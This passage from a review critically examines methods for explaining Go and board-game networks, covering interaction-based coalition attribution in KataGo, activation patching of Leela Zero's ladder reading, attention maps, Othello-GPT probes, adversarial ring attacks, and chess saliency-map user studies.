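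A fairer test would be to fit the patterns to 900 of the masked boards and use them to predict the scores of the other 124. If a few small patterns predicted those scores well, the network's evaluation would really be simple on these boards. If the simplicity came mainly from adjusting individual scores, the predictions would be poor.

### Whether the patterns recur

Zhou and colleagues prefer small patterns because they expect them to recur in other games. They illustrate this with two positions. Three patterns of three stones from the first position also apply to the second, while a pattern of eight stones does not. But three particular stones will reappear together far more often than eight, regardless of how the network treats them, so the comparison would have to allow for how often each shape occurs.

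The evidence that interactions recur comes from other tasks. Li and Zhang argue that an interaction should count as a concept only if it carries over between inputs. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of that work, inputs of the same category shared many of their strongest interactions. In a network that classifies three-dimensional objects, for example, the light and front wheel jointly raised the output for most motorbikes. The dataset labels the parts, so "front wheel" means the same part each time. Go stones have no such labels, so a researcher has to decide whether a shape is still the same one when it is a line closer to the edge or next to different stones.

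Ren and colleagues also argue that sparse interactions must recur, because otherwise a network would have to encode a huge number of them. This assumes that the network stores interactions, but they are calculated from its outputs. A network that counted liberties would have different interactions in different positions, even though one rule produced them all.

All of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In March 2026, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Quanshi Zhang*, listed the papers on the theorem, recurring concepts and coalition attribution as conference publications, but the Go study only as a preprint. The coalition paper, by Zheng and colleagues, also analyses KataGo and credits the Go study as its inspiration, so part of the approach has been peer reviewed. The group's other 2025 papers on interactions are mainly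 about how networks learn and generalise.

Zhou and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2023 and had not revised it by January 2026. They promised to release their code once a venue accepted the paper, but the preprint's record does not link to any code. Ren and colleagues have released code for their own experiments, which would help someone rebuild the basic calculation. To repeat the Go results exactly, that person would also need to know which of KataGo's published networks Zhou and colleagues used, how far into each game they took the positions, which ten stones they selected and how long the fit ran.

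## What Go players made of the extracted patterns

No player could study 100 to 250 patterns for every position, so Zhou and colleagues looked for combinations of stones, which they call coalitions, that appear in many patterns. If KataGo's patterns include {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}, for example, then stones 1, 3 and 8 may form a shape worth learning. The researchers calculated how much each coalition contributes to White's advantage score and asked professional players whether the results made sense.

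### Fifty coalitions

Zhou and colleagues annotated 50 coalitions by hand, with guidance from the professionals. They don't say how many came from KataGo's list of patterns and how many were shapes the players already knew. This matters in a search for new shapes, because a familiar shape can surprise a player only by its value.

That value is the coalition attribution, which gives a coalition its share of every interaction that contains all of its stones. With ten selected stones, a coalition of three gets a share of 128 AND interactions and 128 OR interactions. The result is positive if the coalition favours White and negative if it favours Black. Zhou and colleagues note that a value near zero may come from effects that cancel out.

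Each surrounding stone also gets a score for how strongly it is involved. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the stone's interactions, each divided by the number of stones in that interaction. Because the score ignores signs, a stone that completes a shape can score the same as one that ruins it.

The paper illustrates 16 coalitions from four positions and discusses 13 of them. Nine appear in comparisons that the players accepted, and four in comparisons that conflicted with the players' understanding. These counts don't give a success rate, because Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 16. They say only that many of all 50 coalitions made sense and a few didn't.

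The cases the players accepted all involve stones that seem to contribute little. Stones are numbered separately in each position. In the first position, adding white stone 1 to either {2, 3, 8} or {2, 3, 7} lowered the attribution. Zhou and colleagues concluded that stone 1 was a low-value move. The players agreed that white stones 1, 2 and 3 achieve little together.

In the second position, {1, 5, 8} had a higher attribution than {1, 2, 8}, which Zhou and colleagues took to mean that stone 5 is more valuable than stone 2. The players said that stone 5 protects the other four white stones and that stones 1 and 3 attack two black ones, while stone 2 does much less. Their explanation sounds reasonable but leaves out stone 8, which is in both coalitions. The comparison only measures how well stones 5 and 2 each combine with stones 1 and 8. To rank the two stones overall, Zhou and colleagues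 could have compared their Shapley values, which can be calculated from the same interactions.

In the third position, {1, 2, 3, 8} had a lower attribution than either {1, 3, 8} or {2, 3, 8}. The players explained that with stones 1, 3 and 8 in place, stone 2 wasted a move. By the same reasoning, stone 1 wasted a move if stones 2, 3 and 8 were there first. Both statements could be true if stones 1 and 2 serve the same purpose, but then the wasted move is whichever of the two was played later, and the attributions don't take the order of play into account.

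The players were co-authors of the paper, according to a footnote about keeping them anonymous during review. They could already see the coalitions' attributions when they commented on them. Zhou and colleagues describe no blind comparison in which players judged real and false values without knowing which were which.

### Why a useful stone can lower the attribution

The "wasted move" cases depend on the assumption that a stone is poor if adding it to a coalition lowers the attribution. The formula doesn't support this. Suppose {2, 3, 8} has an interaction of 1.0, {1, 2, 3, 8} has an interaction of 0.5, and all others are zero. With stones 2, 3 and 8 on the board, White's score is 1.0. Adding stone 1 raises it to 1.5, so the stone helps White.

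The attribution of {2, 3, 8} is 1.0 plus three quarters of 0.5, or 1.375. The attribution of {1, 2, 3, 8} is 0.5, because the interaction of 1.0 doesn't contain stone 1 and no longer counts. The attribution drops by 0.875 after a move that improved White's position.

It would also drop if stone 1 did nothing or did harm:

| Interaction of {1, 2, 3, 8} | Effect of adding stone 1 on the score | Attribution of {2, 3, 8} | Attribution of {1, 2, 3, 8} |
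|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.625 | −0.5 |

For the attribution to rise in this example, stone 1 would have to add more than 4.0 to the score, which would raise White's chance of winning from 73% to over 99%.

In general, when stone i joins a coalition S, the attribution falls by

A(S) − A(S ∪ {i}) = Σ (|S| / |T|) × I(T) − Σ (1 / |T|) × I(T)

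Here I(T) is the sum of the AND and OR interactions of T. The first sum runs over the sets that contain all of S but not i, and the second over those that also contain i. The fall therefore mostly measures what the original stones achieve without the new one, so almost any stone added to a strong shape looks wasteful.

Adding a fourth stone would often lower a positive three-stone attribution even if the interactions had no structure. If they were independent random numbers of the same typical size, this would happen about 70% of the time. Anyone who adds white stones to coalitions that favour White should therefore expect to find many "low-value moves".

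A player who calls a move wasted usually means that the stone could have done more elsewhere. The relevant comparison for stone 1 is therefore between the actual position and one where the same stone stands on the best alternative point. Removing the stone and running KataGo again would show only whether the stone helps White, and even a wasted stone is often slightly better than none.

The same problem affects a case in the appendix. Adding black stone 3 to {1, 2, 9} raised the attribution. Zhou and colleagues inferred from this that stone 3 was a low-value move for Black, but the players considered it valuable.

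The players may have been right, and KataGo's evaluation may have matched theirs. If {1, 2, 9} has an interaction of −1.0 and {1, 2, 3, 9} has one of −0.5, adding stone 3 lowers White's score by 0.5, which is good for Black. But the attribution rises from −1.375 for {1, 2, 9} to −0.5 for {1, 2, 3, 9}. The apparent disagreement between the players' judgement and the network's could come entirely from how Zhou and colleagues interpreted the attribution.

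### The coalitions that confused the players

In the third of the four main positions, the combination {6, 7, 8} had an attribution of +1.00 and {3, 6, 7} had −1.15. The players could not see why the first should favour White and the second Black. Zhou and colleagues also list {1, 2, 3, 4} (+1.34) and {1, 2, 3, 9} (−1.71), from the fourth position, as a conflict with human understanding, but they don't record what the players had expected there.

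The opposite signs look stranger than they are because the coalitions in each pair differ by only one stone. In the first pair, every interaction that contains stones 3, 6, 7 and 8 adds the same amount to both attributions, so the gap of 2.15 must come from interactions that contain stones 6 and 7 with either stone 3 or stone 8, but not both. An easier question for the players would have been how stones 3 and 8 differ in their effect on stones 6 and 7.

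An ordinary position can produce the same contrast. Suppose stones 1, 2 and 3 belong to a white group that needs one more eye. White stone 4 secures the eye, while black stone 9 takes away the space for it. The pattern {1, 2, 3, 4} could then have a positive attribution and {1, 2, 3, 9} a negative one, and a beginner could explain both. The professionals could see the real board and presumably ruled out anything this simple.

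The appendix includes more patterns that puzzled the players. In one position they did not understand why {7, 8, 9} favoured Black, and in another why {6, 7, 8} favoured White. In a third, they thought that White had caught black stones 6 and 7 and was ahead, so the attributions of {2, 7, 8, 9} and {4, 6, 8, 9} confused them. These two coalitions presumably favoured Black, but the paper's sentence about them ends before the side they favour is given.

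If so, there may be no contradiction, because a coalition attribution doesn't measure who is ahead or whether stones can escape. White can be winning because of one part of the board while a combination of stones elsewhere reduces the lead. Even caught stones may help Black, for example by forcing White to capture them at a bad time.

### A second study with five hired experts

Zheng and colleagues included a similar Go experiment in their 2025 paper on coalition attribution. They had KataGo play 40 moves against itself, which produces positions from the opening or just after it. Professional players then picked five white and five black stones to analyse. The choice of stones therefore has some basis in Go, but the players' view of which stones belong together also influences which patterns the method can find.

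The researchers selected some coalitions by having professionals mark classical shapes, and others by taking the strongest interactions the method found in KataGo's output. The second way is more likely to turn up unfamiliar patterns, because nobody has to recognise them first. But if the scores contain small irregularities, the strongest of about a thousand interactions will often be one that those irregularities happened to enlarge.

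Zheng and colleagues also corrected for boards with unequal numbers of black and white stones. Their formula as printed adds the average score for each imbalance, whereas Zhou and colleagues subtract it. If a board's score and the average are both 2.0, adding them gives 4.0, which doubles the effect that the correction should remove. This is probably a misprint, but a reader can't confirm that from the attributions alone.

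Their paper does contain a tool that could have made the players' task easier. They propose three measures of whether a model really treats a coalition as a unit. Each runs from 0 to 1:

- R divides a stone's Shapley value into the part from interactions that contain the whole coalition and the part from all its other interactions. It takes the absolute size of each part and reports the first as a share of the two together.
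- R′ does the same with the absolute sizes of the individual interactions, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.
- Q, the share reported earlier for artificial functions, combines the interaction strengths of all the coalition's stones.

For {a, b} in the earlier three-stone example, R is 0.42 for stone a and 0.65 for stone b, R′ is 0.56 and 0.76 respectively, and Q is 0.64. Stone b seems more closely tied to the pair because it has less effect on its own. R can be misleading when effects cancel. If a stone's interactions outside the coalition are +1.0 and −1.0 with equal shares, they add up to zero and R is 1, even though both interactions are large.

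On the artificial functions, R and R′ separated real units from false ones about as well as Q did. Zheng and colleagues also tried the measures on language models that judged whether film reviews were positive. In one of these, BERT-large, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743, compared with 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which splits the name "blair witch".

For Go, they describe calculating only the attributions. Comparing Q for the shapes that professionals marked with Q for random sets of the same size in the same positions would have been useful, and would not have required anyone to explain a particular value. Higher values for the marked shapes would suggest that KataGo combines stones in roughly the way players do. A low Q for an unintelligible pattern would suggest that the pattern was not much of a unit.

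The five experts whom Zheng and colleagues hired compared the coalitions with their own intuition on more boards. On their advice, the researchers excluded coalitions of more than six stones, which often had negligible effects and probably reflected noise. Large interactions still affect the results, because a small coalition's attribution includes a share of the effect of every larger set that contains it. For example, 128 sets contain three particular stones out of ten, and 64 of those sets have seven or more stones.

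Some of the coalitions didn't fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because people judge shapes by reading a few moves ahead, whereas the value network has learned long-term regularities from far more games. The players reportedly said they had learned something new from the patterns, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe what any player learned or name any of the shapes in their discussion. Hiring experts is better than asking co-authors, but this experiment has no blind comparison either.

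### What an unintelligible pattern could mean

Zheng and colleagues' explanation may be right, but it would fit any disagreement between a player and a network. A researcher can test most of the several other possible explanations with KataGo alone.

The easiest explanation to check is that someone has misread a coalition attribution of +1.00 as meaning that the three stones together are worth 1.00 to White in the actual position. Suppose {6, 7, 8} has an AND interaction of 1.6, all ten stones together have one of −2.0, and no other interaction matters. The coalition gets the whole 1.6 and three tenths of −2.0, so its attribution is +1.0. But with all ten stones on the board, both interactions apply in full, so the joint effect of the three stones is −0.4, and a player who says that the combination hurts White would be correct.

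Measuring this joint effect directly takes eight boards. The researcher leaves the other seven selected stones in place and removes every combination of stones 6, 7 and 8. The effect is the total score of the boards missing none or two of the three stones, minus the total score of the boards missing one or all three. These boards lack at most three stones, so they are more realistic than most of the 1,024 in the full calculation. If the result is close to zero or has the opposite sign, the puzzling value came from how KataGo scores emptier boards.

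A pattern can also be an artefact of masking, of the choice of ten stones, or of the adjustments that make the patterns sparse and simple. To test for this, a researcher could keep stones 6, 7 and 8, replace the other seven several times, and repeat the fit with and without the noise allowance. The attribution will vary somewhat, but its sign should rarely change if the pattern is worth teaching.

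The symmetry of the board provides another check. Rotations and reflections turn a Go position into eight versions with the same correct evaluation, although a network may score them slightly differently. Running all 1,024 masked boards in each version takes 8,192 evaluations. If {6, 7, 8} favours White in four versions and Black in the other four, players have little reason to look for its meaning. Comparing several of KataGo's published networks could also help, since a pattern that appears in only one of them is more likely to be a quirk of its training.

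A pattern that passes these tests describes a stable part of how KataGo evaluates positions, but KataGo can be wrong. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* points out that a network with perfect knowledge would give only winning probabilities of 0%, 50% or 100%. Any other number reflects uncertainty about a result that perfect play would determine. A pattern worth 1.0 to White might therefore be a useful generalisation that is false in the position under study.

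Some errors are much cruder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with annotated games against Go programs, includes a game in which the program repeatedly gave away stones beside an opposing group that should have died. When it did so again at move 344, its opponent captured two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions stopped the program from capturing one in return. Three moves after this mistake, the group had two eyes and was alive. If a network misjudges such a group, players who read the sequence correctly have good reason to find its attributions unintelligible.

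Zheng and colleagues contrast the network's long experience with people's short look-ahead, which may be the better guide in a tactical fight. The value network assesses each masked board without playing out any moves. A researcher could let the full program search from the same boards and recalculate the pattern's effect from the results. If the effect disappears as the search gets deeper, the network's initial assessment was probably wrong.

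To test whether a surviving pattern is true of Go, the researcher has to turn it into a prediction about positions that could arise in a game, such as two boards that differ only in where one white stone stands. If the pattern implies that the better placement is worth 1.0 in log-odds to White, and the weaker position is even, White's chance of winning should rise from 50% to 73%. A hundred games from each position are enough to detect that difference. The games should include different programs and opponents that try to exploit the shape, because copies of KataGo may share its mistakes.

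New knowledge is the most interesting explanation, but passing all these tests isn't enough to establish it. The pattern must also be unknown to strong players in general, and the confusion of a few professionals doesn't prove that. Another expert might recognise it immediately, especially if shown a sequence of moves in which it mattered. The pattern must also apply to other positions. If it affects the score on only one board, KataGo may be right about it, but players can't use it in other games.

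### Explanations after the fact

The cases that players understood need testing as much as the ones they didn't. The players approved of the values after seeing them, and four-dan players likewise rated Ling and colleagues' maps after seeing them. Go's vocabulary makes it easy to find a reason afterwards. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) observes that some Go terms, such as atari, have precise meanings, while others are much looser. *Sente*, for example, can refer to a general state of influence or tempo. Players use these terms productively with each other, but a loose term can fit many different attribution maps.

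Suppose four white stones stand close together. A player could explain an attribution of +1.34 by saying that the stones are strong and well connected, or one of −1.34 by saying that they are overconcentrated, meaning that too many stones serve the same purpose. Both are normal descriptions of a compact shape, and either could be right. But if a player would have accepted either value, their agreement with one is not evidence that it is correct.

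"Wasted move" is an especially flexible explanation because it can be used to explain away nearly any value that looks too low for the side that played the stone. The players in Zhou and colleagues' study used it for a white stone that lowered an attribution, and Ling and colleagues suggested it for white stones that seemed to help Black.

Before seeing any attributions, the players could easily have predicted which side each of the 50 coalitions favours. Guessing would produce 32 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. Coalitions from the same position share stones and interactions, so they aren't fully independent, and a careful study would use more positions instead of more coalitions from each. It would also need to check that players couldn't succeed by answering "White" whenever most of the stones were white.

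A low score would show that the players found the accepted cases easier to explain than to predict. It would not prove that the attributions are wrong, since players may misunderstand what the number measures, or KataGo may judge the position more accurately than they do. The players could also rate their confidence in each prediction. The best coalitions to examine further would be those that several players predict confidently and get wrong in the same way, because the recorded predictions would show that the result was unexpected before anyone tried to explain it.

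## Evidence from inside the networks and from their search

Researchers can test whether a network uses a pattern by changing the signals inside the network and measuring the effect on its output. This is more direct evidence than the judgement of players, who can tell only whether the pattern makes sense in Go. The most detailed study of this kind in Go concerns ladders, which are convenient to study because one distant stone can decide the outcome, so it is clear which stone an explanation should highlight.

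### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies Leela Zero's largest network, which has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers. Each block produces 256 channels, each a grid of 361 numbers, one for each point on the board. Du preferred Leela Zero to KataGo because KataGo's input marks the stones that a ladder would capture, while Leela Zero has to compute this from the stones alone.

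The experiment used 50 pairs of positions in which Black could continue a ladder. In one position of each pair, a white stone in the ladder's path would let White escape. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without that stone and 3.4% with it. This comparison is a stone-removal test, and it correctly attributes a large effect to the distant stone.

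Du then used activation patching to find out which parts of the network carry that effect. The method runs the network on the board with the white stone and records its internal signals. It then runs the network on the board without the stone, but overwrites some of the signals with the recorded ones. The effect of the patch is

(log P_patched − log P_without) / (log P_with − log P_without)

where P is the probability of continuing the ladder. The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 100% if the network responds as it would with the white stone on the board.

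Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a drop in the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch replaced only 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

This is much stronger evidence than a picture of bright channels. But the patch covered the whole board, so it identifies a channel rather than a region. Patching the same channel only along the ladder's path would show where on the board the signal matters.

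Channel 118 doesn't fully detect ladders on its own either. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely changed, so something else in the network must recognise the ladder. Du also traced 154 combinations of block and channel that help to form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the effect on the move, well short of 79.9%.

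The result applies to ladders running in one diagonal direction, with two starting lengths. The network seems to have similar early channels for the other three directions. Information travels at most two lines per block, so a stone fifteen lines away cannot affect the signals at the ladder move before about the seventh or eighth block, and so the network can't have finished judging such a long ladder by the fifth block.

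Some of the study's other findings show that pictures of a network's activity can mislead. Several channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder move by move, but they had no causal role in the network's choice. Leela Zero also stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard patterns across the board and uses the top edge to store information about passing, so a bright area in such a picture doesn't always refer to the stones at that location.

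Du confirmed this with four rotations of one artificial position. The rotations are equivalent in Go, but Du predicted from the network's weights that one of them would make passing more likely. The network gave passing two to three times as much probability in that rotation as in the others, a difference that a player could not explain from the board.

### Why attention is not attribution

Convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined them with transformer blocks, which let every point collect information from the whole board at once. For each point i, a transformer block calculates a set of positive weights a_ij that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the signals v_j from all the points:

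new signal at i = Σ a_ij × v_j

An attention map colours the board by the weights for one chosen point.

Ju and colleagues show three such maps for Go. One highlights only white stones that survive to the end of the game, although they are scattered over the board. Another highlights the open centre but not three areas that one player has already surrounded. The third is for a position where Black can save three stones by starting a ladder escape at the chosen point. It highlights those stones and the distant black stone they will connect to.

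These maps look like a Go player's analysis, but the network produces so many that some would probably resemble a Go concept by chance. Each of its three transformer blocks calculates four separate sets of weights, known as heads, and each head gives one map for each of the 361 points, making 4,332 maps for every position. A better test would be to check whether the head that highlighted living stones also does so in a hundred other positions.

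Even a map that passed this test would not be an attribution. Suppose 90% of a point's attention goes to point A and 10% to point B. If, at full weight, A's signal would raise White's score by 0.1 and B's would lower it by 3.0, their weighted contributions are +0.09 and −0.30. B affects the score more, although the map shows nine times as much attention on A. The map also doesn't show that B's effect is negative.

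The signal at a point also depends on other stones, out to at least six lines away, because three convolutional blocks come before the first transformer block. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats attention maps as useful clues that need causal tests, as Atrey and colleagues do with saliency maps. To test the ladder map, a researcher could set the attention weight on the distant black stone to zero and check whether the escape becomes less likely.

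Ju and colleagues tested whether the network contains information about ladders. They froze the network and trained an additional output to predict whether the stones would escape. Counting uncertain predictions as wrong, this output was right for 80% of 166,500 test positions, compared with 59% for a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks. This shows that the transformer blocks make the outcome easier to read from the network's signals, but not that the network uses that information to choose a move.

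### Changing the board inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* connects the two questions by first finding information in a network and then changing it. Othello-GPT, the network behind the Othello maps described earlier, receives only a list of moves, not the board itself. The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal signals. For the version trained on random legal games, the best probes misclassified fewer than 2% of squares.

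To change a square, the researchers adjusted the internal signals x in small steps:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the change in later layers because the network otherwise partly restored the square's original state. A square's value on the latent saliency map is how much the predicted move's probability falls after the change.

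*Emergent World Representations* gives good evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. The researchers tested their method on 1,000 altered boards by comparing the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal there. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had no effect. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

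Latent saliency maps avoid some of the problems with masked boards because the network still receives a real game, with no squares emptied. The altered internal signals may still be unlike anything that occurs naturally. Othello-GPT handled impossible boards well when finding legal moves, but a Go network might not handle them well when estimating who is winning.

A Go version could still test how a group's status affects the winning estimate. If a researcher found the signals that record whether a group is alive, they could change those signals while leaving every stone in place. Unlike removing stones, this would give neighbouring chains no extra liberties, so any change in the estimate would come from the group's status alone.

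Stones or discs that can substitute for each other remain a problem. An Othello move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line. If it traps discs along two, changing either line alone leaves the move legal, so the map shows little effect for either. *Emergent World Representations* describes this as a combination of AND and OR logic and leaves extracting it to future research.

The paper also concluded that simple linear probes could not read the board well. Nanda and colleagues later overturned this with linear probes that read every square almost perfectly, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with Go, since a linear record is easier to find and change.

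### Predicted ownership

KataGo's ownership prediction, which Wu added to speed up training, already maps the board by giving each point a number from −1 to +1, depending on which player will probably own it at the end of the game. For example, if the network predicts that White will capture a black group, the map shows that group's points as White's.

But the points that matter most to the winning estimate may not be the brightest. Suppose each player has a secure corner of the same size and the game depends on whether a black group in the centre lives. The corners will be the brightest parts of the map, while the values for the central group may be close to zero.

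Researchers can get closer to an explanation by changing the position and measuring how ownership responds. If removing one stone from a white wall makes a black group much more likely to live and affects nothing else, the test shows which stone matters and what it does. An attribution based on the estimated chance of winning would give the stone only a single number.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) add stones instead of removing them. In each trial, they place a stone on a random empty point for the player whose turn it is and record how predicted ownership shifts around each chain and in each contested area. After many trials, they link chains and areas whose shifts tend to occur together. If a stone shifts ownership by 0.4 around one chain and by 0.2 around another, that trial adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to their connection.

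They designed this to measure how much the different parts of a position depend on one another, and used it to compare professional games from 1980 to 2026. It isn't an explanation of individual moves, and its links don't come from KataGo alone. The formula also multiplies each link by

e^(−d/L), where L = √(m/π)

Here d is the distance between the two units in steps along the lines, and m is the number of legal moves. With 250 legal moves, L is about 8.9. A stone fifteen lines away along a ladder's diagonal is 30 steps away, so the formula reduces the strength of its link to about 3% of the original value. An explanation built this way would give almost no weight to the stone that decides the ladder, though the formula may be reasonable for measuring general tension.

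Ownership and the winning estimate are also separate outputs of the same network, and the network might calculate one without relying on the other. One expert who commented on Du's study describes a small network that was trained only to predict human moves but developed an internal signal resembling territory. Such information evidently helps networks, but researchers can find out how much a particular winning estimate depends on it only by intervening on the network.

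### Circular groups as a test

Strong Go programs misjudge large groups that form a ring. These groups are a good test for explanations because there is a definite error to find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack in which the opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

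A faithful attribution should give the ring a large value in KataGo's favour, since the high rating depends on the ring surviving. But it would do the same for a large group that really was safe. The map would direct a player to the right stones, but the player would still have to notice that those stones were about to be captured.

A removal test could give a more distinctive sign. If the error depends on the ring being closed, removing one of its stones should sharply lower KataGo's estimate, even though the group was already lost. The attribution studies by Ling, Zhou, Zheng and their colleagues report no such test. Ling and colleagues published theirs before researchers discovered the attack. Zhou and colleagues' method would have difficulty with a ring of dozens of stones, because it treats only ten stones as players.

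*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring of stones. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training KataGo on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

This suggests where the error becomes visible, but the channels could be reacting to the ring without causing the wrong rating. Activation patching could show whether they cause it. If copying these channels' activations from the broken ring to the closed one made KataGo rate the closed ring as in danger, the channels would be part of the cause.

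The same expert who commented on Du's study suggests that the network counts eyes incorrectly. It may pass a partial count from stone to stone, so that in a ring of stones the count goes round and adds to itself. Since a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive in the training games, an inflated count would make the network very confident that the group is alive. This is untested, but a stone map could not show such an error, since it might highlight all the right stones even if the network had counted the same eye twice.

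Predicted ownership shows the mistake more directly. Ju and colleagues trained their networks to predict ownership and tested them on 24 games with circular groups. A network that was completely confident in the wrong owner would have a squared error of 4, the maximum. The purely convolutional network averaged 2.58, and its error exceeded 3.5 in 11 of the games. The network with transformer blocks averaged 1.07 and did better in 20 of the 24.

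The network with transformer blocks also resisted the attack better when both networks played on from these positions against the original attacking program. The attack succeeded in 24% of games against it, compared with 70% against the convolutional network. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and defences that stop a known attack have often failed against a new one.

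Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against adversarial attacks. KataGo's developer had added circular positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. A network trained for nine rounds against successive attackers lost 81% of games to another new attacker, at 512 visits. Replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer design did not remove the weakness either.

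These are severe failures, but they don't show how KataGo networks trained since May 2024 would perform. They also don't contradict Ju and colleagues' results, because a network can handle 24 known positions better and still lose to an opponent trained to find its remaining mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network complicates this explanation, because it had the same weakness despite learning from a million human games instead of self-play. Perhaps both kinds of training lead to the weakness because large rings are rare in both kinds of games.

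### Explaining the search

Search can correct some of the network's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker won every game when KataGo played without search, about 96% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. The attacker's win rate falls slowly as search increases, probably because KataGo still uses the same network to evaluate the positions the search reaches.

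In other positions, a short search may lead the program to reject the move the network ranked first. Du didn't run the search, so the measured effect of channel 118 is only on the policy network's probabilities. Even if the patch lowers the probability of a good ladder move, the program might still examine the move, find that White can't escape and play it. To measure the channel's effect on the move played, a researcher would have to apply the patch in every evaluation during the search.

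There is much less research on explaining tree search than on explaining networks. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* that only a handful of approaches exist and that most concern single-player games. One earlier system answers logical queries about the search tree. The paper's own prototype turns search statistics into sentences and works with Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games.

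The prototype draws on optional additions to the search. One tracks positions where the search has proved a win or a loss, so the program can explain that a move wins by force and list the most likely continuation. Another records each move's average result across all the simulated games, whatever the position.

In one example from the game Breakthrough, three moves have better general averages than the chosen one. But the chosen move does much better as a reply to the opponent's last move, and its estimated chance of winning is 13 percentage points higher than that of the next best option. A player could learn from this that a normally mediocre move works well here, but the explanation doesn't identify the pieces that make the difference.

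The sentences can also mislead. In an example from Gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, the program describes the position as balanced and gives its chosen move a 55% chance of winning. It also lists 89 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses, and it rates one rejected move 45 percentage points higher, which would make that move a certain win. Many of these ratings probably come from just one or two simulated games each. The text attributes the choice to another statistic, so a reader could easily think the program had ignored dozens of winning moves.

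Kowalski and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and their examples don't include Go. Programs like KataGo evaluate positions with a network instead of simulating games to the end, so some of these statistics would need replacing. The likely continuation and the comparison with rejected moves would be easier to reuse.

Combining such an explanation with stone removal would take fairly little computation. For a position with 100 stones, running a search of 1,600 visits on the original board and once with each stone missing takes 161,600 evaluations. The searches also provide a continuation for each board, so if removing a distant stone changes the program's preferred move, a player could replay both continuations. In a ladder, the player could see the fleeing stones escape in one and run out of liberties in the other.

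## Whether explanations help players

A map can reflect the network accurately, or look right to an expert, without making anyone a better player. Researchers have to compare what players do with and without the map to find out whether it helps. The few studies that approximate this comparison are mostly about chess. For Go, the best evidence comes from professional games played before and after strong programs became available.

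### Puzzles with and without a map

Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles from a website. The players had Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, of 1600 to 2000, and the puzzles had an average rating of 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. One was SARFA, which favours pieces that matter specifically for the chosen move. The other two were older methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and one by Iyer and colleagues.

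| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players with SARFA's maps solved more puzzles than players without a map, and were faster. Players with Iyer and colleagues' maps solved fewer than half as many as players without one, and took 25 seconds longer. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than no map, but their table shows worse results on both measures. In the same table, SARFA improved accuracy by 32 or 48 percentage points and cut solving time by 6% or 34%, depending on which older method it is compared with, but their introduction gives these improvements as nearly 25% and 31%.

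If every player attempted every puzzle and the four conditions came up equally often, each percentage is based on 150 answers. The 16-point gap between SARFA and no map would then be nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But this calculation treats the answers as independent, and there were only fifteen puzzles, so a few in which SARFA's map revealed the solution could account for much of the gap.

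The maps may have given the solution away. Each puzzle has one good move, which a strong chess program such as Stockfish will normally find, so a map that explains the program's move is a hint computed from the answer. A simpler hint, such as highlighting the piece that has to move, might have helped just as much.

The study also measured how players performed while looking at the maps, but didn't test them later without the maps. Go players can't consult a map during a tournament game, so maps help them there only if studying them beforehand improves their play. Someone who solves a puzzle faster because the right pieces are highlighted may learn less from it than someone who had to find those pieces alone.

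A bad map can be worse for players than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. Players evidently pay attention to what a map highlights, so adding an untested map to a Go program could make its users worse at reading positions.

### Teaching grandmasters with examples

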